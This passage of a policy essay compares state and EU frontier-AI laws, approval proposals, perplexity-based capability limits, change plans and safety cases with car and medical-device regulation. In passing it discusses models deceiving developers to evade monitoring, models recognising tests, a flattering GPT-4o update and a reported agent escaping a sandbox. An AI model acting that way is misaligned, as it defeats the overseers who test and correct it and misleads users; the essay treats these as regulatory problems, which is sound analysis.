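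The statute does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Carmakers and device makers also apply the change test themselves, but an authority or Congress wrote that test, whereas a large AI developer writes its own. The developer can also change the test, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report but do not need a framework, so the law neither sets their threshold nor requires them to publish one.

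New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs in letting a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services adopt rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The office could perhaps use this power to define a substantial modification. Large developers must also file a statement with the office every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing that would identify a model's version.

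Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, has the same trigger. Large developers must supply the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make versions easier to compare. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an annual audit start a year later. It sets no separate date for transparency reports. Read literally, it requires large developers in 2027 to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause few problems, because California already requires them to have one.

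None of the three laws would have helped much with the GPT-4o update. Even if OpenAI had treated the update as a substantial modification, the required report would have covered catastrophic risks and general facts about the model, neither of which includes an increase in flattery.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York considered a similar requirement but left it out of its final law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, 2026).

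From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents. It must assess the developer's internal controls and report any material departures from the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

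The audit checks whether the company complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports, including whether it followed its own criteria for substantial modifications. An auditor could ask why the company released a major update without a transparency report. But unlike UN Regulation 156, which applies to carmakers, the law does not require developers to record their reasons for each update. Without a record, the auditor would have to reconstruct the decision from any surviving emails and test results.

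A company can also pass the audit with weak criteria. If its framework calls an update substantial only after a year of further training, the auditor can confirm that the company followed this rule, but the law sets no stricter rule to check it against. In this respect, the audit resembles the UN audits of safety management systems, but it lacks the safety case that accompanies them.

### When a developer must report an incident

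| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after establishing it or having reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened |
| If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
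| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The deadlines are strict compared with the yearly figures that carmakers report under UN Regulation 171, but the definition of an incident is narrow. In all three states, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
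- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with certain weapons, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal closely directed a model in an attack on a hospital's network that cost the hospital $300 million, the attack would probably not be reportable, because the damage is too small and because a person was in charge throughout.

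The fourth category is broader in one way, because a developer must report certain deception before anyone is hurt. This makes it similar to a leading indicator for cars, but it depends on the developer noticing the deception. None of the categories would show whether ordinary errors had become more common after an update. UN Regulation 171 requires separate figures when a driver assistance system changes significantly, but the AI rules have no equivalent. The states will publish incidents only in anonymised, combined form.

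### The same weights with a new tool

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has a chatbot whose model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. In March 2028, the developer gives the chatbot a tool for running programs on an internet-connected computer, without changing the model's weights. The chatbot now solves 20 of 50 hacking exercises, up from 5 without the tool.

Under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the tool does not create a new model, and the developer needs no approval. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, it should treat the higher score as a material change in capabilities, and must therefore finish a new risk assessment and update its report before release. If it has not signed, it must still assess and reduce systemic risk under the Act, but has more freedom to argue about how and when to do so.

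**EU rules for high-risk systems.** A recruitment company uses the model in software that ranks job applicants, and turns on the tool so that the software can look them up online. The purpose is the same, but the software now ranks people on information that the company did not test. If the company did not plan for this at the first assessment, and the searches affect a requirement such as accuracy, it has to carry out a new assessment. The recruitment company has this duty because it is the provider of the ranking system. The model's developer might not know that the software ranks applicants.

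**California and New York.** The developer could argue that it has not modified its model, since both laws define a frontier model by its training and a tool is separate software. A stricter reading, based on the laws' purpose, would count the tool as a modification because it quadruples the model's success at hacking. Whether the developer must publish a new report depends largely on its own framework. It can release the tool without one if the framework measures modification by further training, but not if the framework uses scores on dangerous tasks.

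In either case, if the company's old report says the chatbot poses little risk of cyberattacks and the company keeps repeating this after seeing the new score, it may break the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

In Illinois, the trigger and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York, but an auditor will review the company's compliance at some point during the year. If the audit is in December, the tool will have been in use for nine months before an outsider has to consider whether the company should have published a report.

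The result changes if another company adds the tool to a product built on the developer's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build applications on others' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. The definitions in California and Illinois also cover only those who train frontier models. Adding a tool uses no training computation, so the EU's one-third presumption does not apply. The chatbot would be just as good at hacking, but the company that added the tool would probably have no duty under any of these laws to assess that risk, unless its product counted as a high-risk system.

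## Applying these methods to frontier models

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing or changing a frontier model. In October 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system like the FDA's, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

### Proposals modelled on the FDA and on aviation

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed procedure, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need a training authorisation before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Its application would describe the model, the timetable, the abilities the developer expected at each stage and the protections against theft.

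During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" with the conditions of lawful use and instructions for keeping the model safe after release. The procedure suits the industry in some ways, because few companies can afford to train frontier models and they all do so in similar stages.

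According to the paper, American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But aircraft engineers already know how to test a wing. The paper lists writing a complete set of requirements and finding reliable experiments for them among the main challenges. The procedure therefore helps a regulator decide when to test a model, but gives much less guidance on how to test it.

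The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws lessons from the FDA for overseeing frontier models. It recommends requiring approval before release, putting the burden of proof on the developer, and having the regulator examine the most important safety evidence itself.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, is more doubtful. Its account of the FDA gives a good reason for review before sale, because enforcement often comes long after the harm, too late to put it right. But the AI Now Institute (2024) thinks the FDA's approach works best for finished applications, and that applying it to the underlying model may raise "potentially intractable challenges". It also wants regulators to judge safety and effectiveness together. The FDA can weigh the cases that X-ray software misses against those it finds, but no regulator could add up the benefits of a general-purpose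 model, because they come from thousands of unrelated uses.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation for frontier AI in a 2024 paper. They found that it fits poorly in several ways: the product is hard to define, nobody can put sensible probabilities on some of the harms, risks may spread from one system to another, and many companies share the work of building and running a system. They did not reject approval outright, but thought regulators would first have to learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests.

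### What one certificate would cover

A vehicle type includes cars that share their essential characteristics. Defining a frontier model's type by its weights alone would be too narrow, since a developer can change the product's behaviour without changing the weights. A useful certificate would cover a configuration: the weights, the hidden instructions, the tools, the safeguards, the limit on computing per answer and the rules for choosing which model answers each question.

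Even a simple product with two models, four sets of tools and three levels of computing has 24 configurations. The authority could test the worst case, as it does for brakes, but it would need a different worst case for each danger. The worst case for help with hacking is the stronger model with every tool and the most computing. For ordinary mistakes, it is probably the cheaper model with the least computing. Nobody knows in advance which configuration is worst for flattery.

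The certificate would also need a version identifier. The developer could calculate a checksum of the weights and all the settings, register it with the authority and store it with every conversation. Two numbers would be sensible, one for the approval and one for the exact build, because the single number in Regulation 156 can refer to several versions of the software.

Checking the number is harder for a chatbot than for a car. An inspector can plug a reader into a car's diagnostic socket, but a chatbot runs on the developer's servers. Without access to those, the inspector has to rely on what the developer reports. Outsiders could run a fixed test every night, as Innolitics suggested for device makers, but they might miss small changes.

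### Perplexity as a limit on ability

WP.29 first limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a similar limit for AI, on ability instead of speed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If *p* were always 50 per cent, the score would be 0.69. A lower score means better predictions. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

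According to a passage in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects new and transformative abilities once scores reach about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

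A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed limits of this kind in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

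A limit could become relevant soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the scores OpenAI published for 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate and takes less than eight months at the new one. The test text comes from OpenAI's own program code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI admits the amount of text is small.

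Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and follow instructions. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of his figures, in which a higher index means a more capable model.

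| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four models and would reach a limit on loss first, yet o1 and o3 are more capable. Kaplan also argues that a developer can shift the loss by changing the training or the test format, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

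Average loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose that one model splits a document into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 1,800 tokens with an average of 0.65. The total loss is 1,170 for both, so they predict the document equally well, but only the second would have fallen below a limit of 0.69. Measuring loss per character of a shared text would fix this, but it would still miss the effects of reinforcement learning.

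Kaplan has the stronger argument when it comes to certifying a product that changes after release. A perplexity score describes the model after pretraining, so it stays the same when the developer adds a tool, loosens a filter or trains the model further on users' ratings. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter people would not have changed it. Perplexity could still be useful earlier, as a warning that the next base model needs a much closer look. Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, so the two companies also disagree less than it may seem.

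Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. They prefer a definition that counts some harmless work to one that companies can escape by relabelling their projects. This limit would not require measuring how capable a model is, but an auditor would have to classify the company's computing jobs, and a small job that removes a safeguard would barely add to the total.

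### A change plan for a chatbot

A certificate for a model also needs a threshold for which changes require new approval. The amount of further training is a poor threshold, for the same reasons as the EU's one-third rule. The FDA's wording would work better. Under it, a developer would need new approval for any change that could significantly increase a dangerous ability, weaken a safeguard or make ordinary answers worse, compared with the approved version. The developer would also have to keep a record of its reasons for every update it released without seeking approval, as carmakers must.

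Most developers would cross such a threshold often, so they would want a change plan. The following hypothetical plan covers a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers and gets an update every month.

| Permitted under the plan | Needs a new approval |
|---|---|
| Further training in accuracy, programming or languages | Training for a new kind of output, such as video |
| Corrections to the hidden instructions | Instructions for a new purpose, such as therapy |
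| Stricter safeguards | Looser safeguards on biology, chemistry or hacking |
| Sending more questions to another approved model | New tools that act outside the conversation |
| Up to twice the approved computing per answer | More computing than that, or offering the weights for download |

Every permitted change except a stricter safeguard must pass three tests before release. An urgent new filter can go out at once, and the developer tests it afterwards. Testers use the complete product with all its tools and the most computing a customer can buy. This is how the plan's first update, which is meant to improve programming, does:

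| Test | Limit in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful answers to 30,000 dangerous requests | 0 | 0 |
| Hacking exercises solved, out of 500 | 59 | 71 |
| Users' obviously bad ideas endorsed, out of 2,000 | 100 | 84 |

The update fails because it is too good at hacking. The approved version solved 50 exercises. The plan allows at most 59, because the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share solved must stay below 15 per cent. A plan for a frontier model needs a maximum for dangerous ability as well as the minimum for useful ability that a medical plan sets. The two can conflict, because better programmers tend to be better hackers. The developer can train the model again or ask the authority to approve the new version, perhaps with stronger safeguards.

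By the zero-failure bound, the first test needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A developer that must repeat the test for every monthly update needs about 360,000 trials a year. If an expert spends five minutes grading each answer, one round takes 2,500 hours. Grading the answers with a program costs much less, but if the program misses one harmful answer in ten, the test only shows a rate below 1 in 9,000.

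The trials must also be independent. If testers write 300 requests and reword each one 100 times, the resulting 30,000 requests provide much less evidence than the formula assumes. Models can recognise tests, so a clean result may show only how they behave when tested, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars.

Requiring zero failures is harsh, because a version with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would still fail the test about one time in four. The plan could instead allow one failure in about 47,500 requests, which gives the same confidence and would let that version pass about 92 per cent of the time. The developer has to choose between the two rules before seeing the results.

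The robotaxi company reused its braking tests after a small change. The developer would find it harder to reuse its old trials, because one new line in a language model's instructions can affect answers on any subject. The developer might be able to justify a smaller repeat test after such a change, but after further training it would probably have to start the trials again.

The last part of the plan is the rollback trigger. Each update first goes to a randomly chosen 5 per cent of users for a week. Independent reviewers read 20,000 of these users' conversations, with permission. The approved version gives a seriously wrong answer in 0.5 per cent of conversations, so the reviewers expect to find about 100 conversations with such an answer. If they find 130 or more, the developer must restore the previous version within 24 hours, which is about how long OpenAI needed for a rollback in April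 2025.

This trigger would almost certainly catch a doubling of the error rate, but it would catch a 25% rise only about a third of the time. Counting doesn't work for rare and severe events, so the developer must also roll back after a single confirmed case in which the model gives serious help with a weapon or evades its monitors. The developer must keep the old version ready to run and tell the authority about every rollback.

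### The safety argument and its expiry date

A product can pass all three tests and still be unsafe, so the authority would also want a safety case. In a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent the system from causing one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

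The first argument is the easiest to check. If a model can't solve even simple hacking exercises with every tool and plenty of help, it is unlikely to be able to break into a power station. But this argument holds only until the model gets better. A developer that relies on it should state which test score would invalidate it, and should have the next argument ready before an updated model reaches that score.

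The second argument relies on safeguards, often in several layers. As with the robotaxi's cameras and lidar, the developer can multiply the layers' failure rates only if the layers fail independently. An attacker deliberately looks for requests that get past every layer, so the authority should give the multiplied rate almost no weight until skilled people have tried to defeat the combined layers. Pachocki wants developers to agree on ways to attack safety cases like this before they first use their next models.

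The third argument has little support yet. It would require evidence about what a model will do when it believes nobody is watching, which ordinary tests cannot easily provide.

### Auditors and examiners

An authority that approves a change plan also has to check that the company follows it. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026) describes a voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with the White House in September 2026. The accord includes independent audits, and President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

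Illinois's auditors will mostly check whether a company followed its own rules. An approved change plan would give auditors more to check against, so they could also check whether the testers wrote new requests, how many versions failed before one passed, and whether the identifier in the logs matches the version that passed.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Such a body could pay enough to hire people who understand the models, but it would also depend on the companies it supervises.

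*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and proposes placing independent examiners inside the companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. This suits monthly updates better than an annual audit does, because an examiner on the premises could see a rushed test before the release instead of reading about it a year later. But examiners who work beside a company's engineers for years may come to share their view, a risk the RDW also faces with Tesla.

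### Switching a model off

A frontier model is easier to control than a car in one respect, because its developer can disable it worldwide. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. The government lifted the restrictions after several weeks, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), which links them to cybersecurity concerns.

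A government can have a hosted model withdrawn without waiting for owners to visit a workshop, as many vehicle recalls require. But everyone who depends on the model then loses access, including medical device makers whose products use it. If an update introduced the fault, returning to the last approved version would usually do less damage. A certificate should therefore state which findings justify a rollback, which justify a complete suspension, and what the developer must show to resume service.

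Developers want that power to be narrow. Anthropic has reportedly shown lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) say it would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. A narrow power protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it would also prevent the government from acting on an update that made medical or financial answers slightly worse for hundreds of millions of people. Monitoring of cars and devices is already poor at finding this kind of harm.

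### The case against approval

**Frontier models have no bounded use.** People use a chatbot for homework, contracts, medical questions and programming, and a failure rate measured on one of these is little help in predicting the others. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 separately for 100 uses would take 3 million trials without a failure. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) proposes instead that existing laws apply by default to AI in each industry. This is sensible for hiring software or software that reads X-rays, but it does less to address help with weapons or hacking, because these dangers come from the model itself and no industry regulator is responsible for it.

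Type approval depends on tests that different laboratories can repeat, but frontier AI has few agreed tests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which favours strict rules, criticises the lack of a common hazard scale for AI like the one for nuclear facilities. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the task is also getting harder, because models soon outgrow the tests. A regulator might write a hacking test in January and find by December that every model passes it. Continually replacing the tests would make it harder to compare an update with a version approved two years earlier.

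Frontier developers could capture their regulator, because the people who know most about the models work for them. The regulator would need those people's help to write the tests, and might hire staff from the developers and lose staff to them. Large developers could also support expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. Publishing test results and having a second team review important decisions would help. Neither would address the risk Gadinis has in mind, that a government uses approval to reward or punish companies for political reasons.

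**Delay.** Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If an assessment took 18 months, as the RDW's did with Tesla, that length would double five times, and newer models could handle tasks 32 times as long by the time the authority approved the original one. The approved model might well be safe, but few people would want it. Delay can also make products less safe by holding up repairs, so the invented plan allows stricter safeguards to take effect immediately.

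Getting approval from several authorities would take even longer. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), a critique of Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed federal framework, argues that a federal law must replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Carmakers had the same complaint about national rules, and the 1958 Agreement addressed it through mutual recognition of approvals. For AI, mutual recognition would encourage developers to seek approval from the most lenient authority.

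**Open weights.** Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The developer can't update, monitor or withdraw the downloaded copies, and revoking a model's certificate doesn't affect people who already have it. Anyone with modest skill can also remove the safeguards by training the model further. An authority would therefore have to test the model without its safeguards, after a serious attempt to make it more dangerous, and assume that the approval is permanent.

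That is a much stricter requirement than for a hosted model, and supporters of open models could fairly call it a ban on the most capable ones. It would also hinder researchers outside the large companies, who use open weights to study how models fail. An approval system in one country could not stop people from downloading a model that a developer had published in another.

How serious some of these objections are depends on what the certificate states. The lack of a bounded use nearly rules out a certificate stating that a general-purpose model is safe. It is much less of a problem for one stating that a hosted model, in a given configuration, stayed below set limits on a few dangerous abilities. Open weights are a problem for both kinds of certificate.

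### Where the comparison with cars and devices breaks down

Car and device regulators mostly deal with accidents. A criminal may search for the one wording in 10,000 that makes a chatbot give a harmful answer, whereas a driver doesn't search for the one junction in 10,000 where the car's software fails. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is 63 per cent (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Software can make that many attempts cheaply. Once somebody finds a wording that works, others can copy it, so a failure that was rare in the test can become common in use. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of who is asking and how many times they may try.

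Frontier models, unlike braking systems, also acquire abilities that nobody planned. Pachocki writes that "we may not be testing for" the next abilities today, so any list of requirements written in advance could miss them. Users can discover an ability months after release by asking in a new way or giving the model more time. The certificate would then be wrong, but because the developer had changed nothing, no change threshold would alert the authority. Regular retesting of unchanged models could help, especially after a new method of using them becomes public.

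Recalls work because most defects cause harm gradually. After a few cars crash, the maker can find the fault and repair the rest. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, the first incident might be the disaster, and a rollback within 24 hours would come too late. A rollback also can't recover stolen data, though that harm is smaller. For harms as large as a virus release, evidence of safety has to come before the model is released, and the rollback trigger can only prevent a repeat.

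Finally, a car in a factory does not endanger the public, so type approval can wait until the maker wants to sell it, but a model may cause harm before its release. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it during training. A certificate at release would have come too late to prevent that escape. *Certified Safe* therefore starts its scheme with an authorisation before training. Because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested, the regulator can judge only the developer's security, plans and forecasts at that stage.
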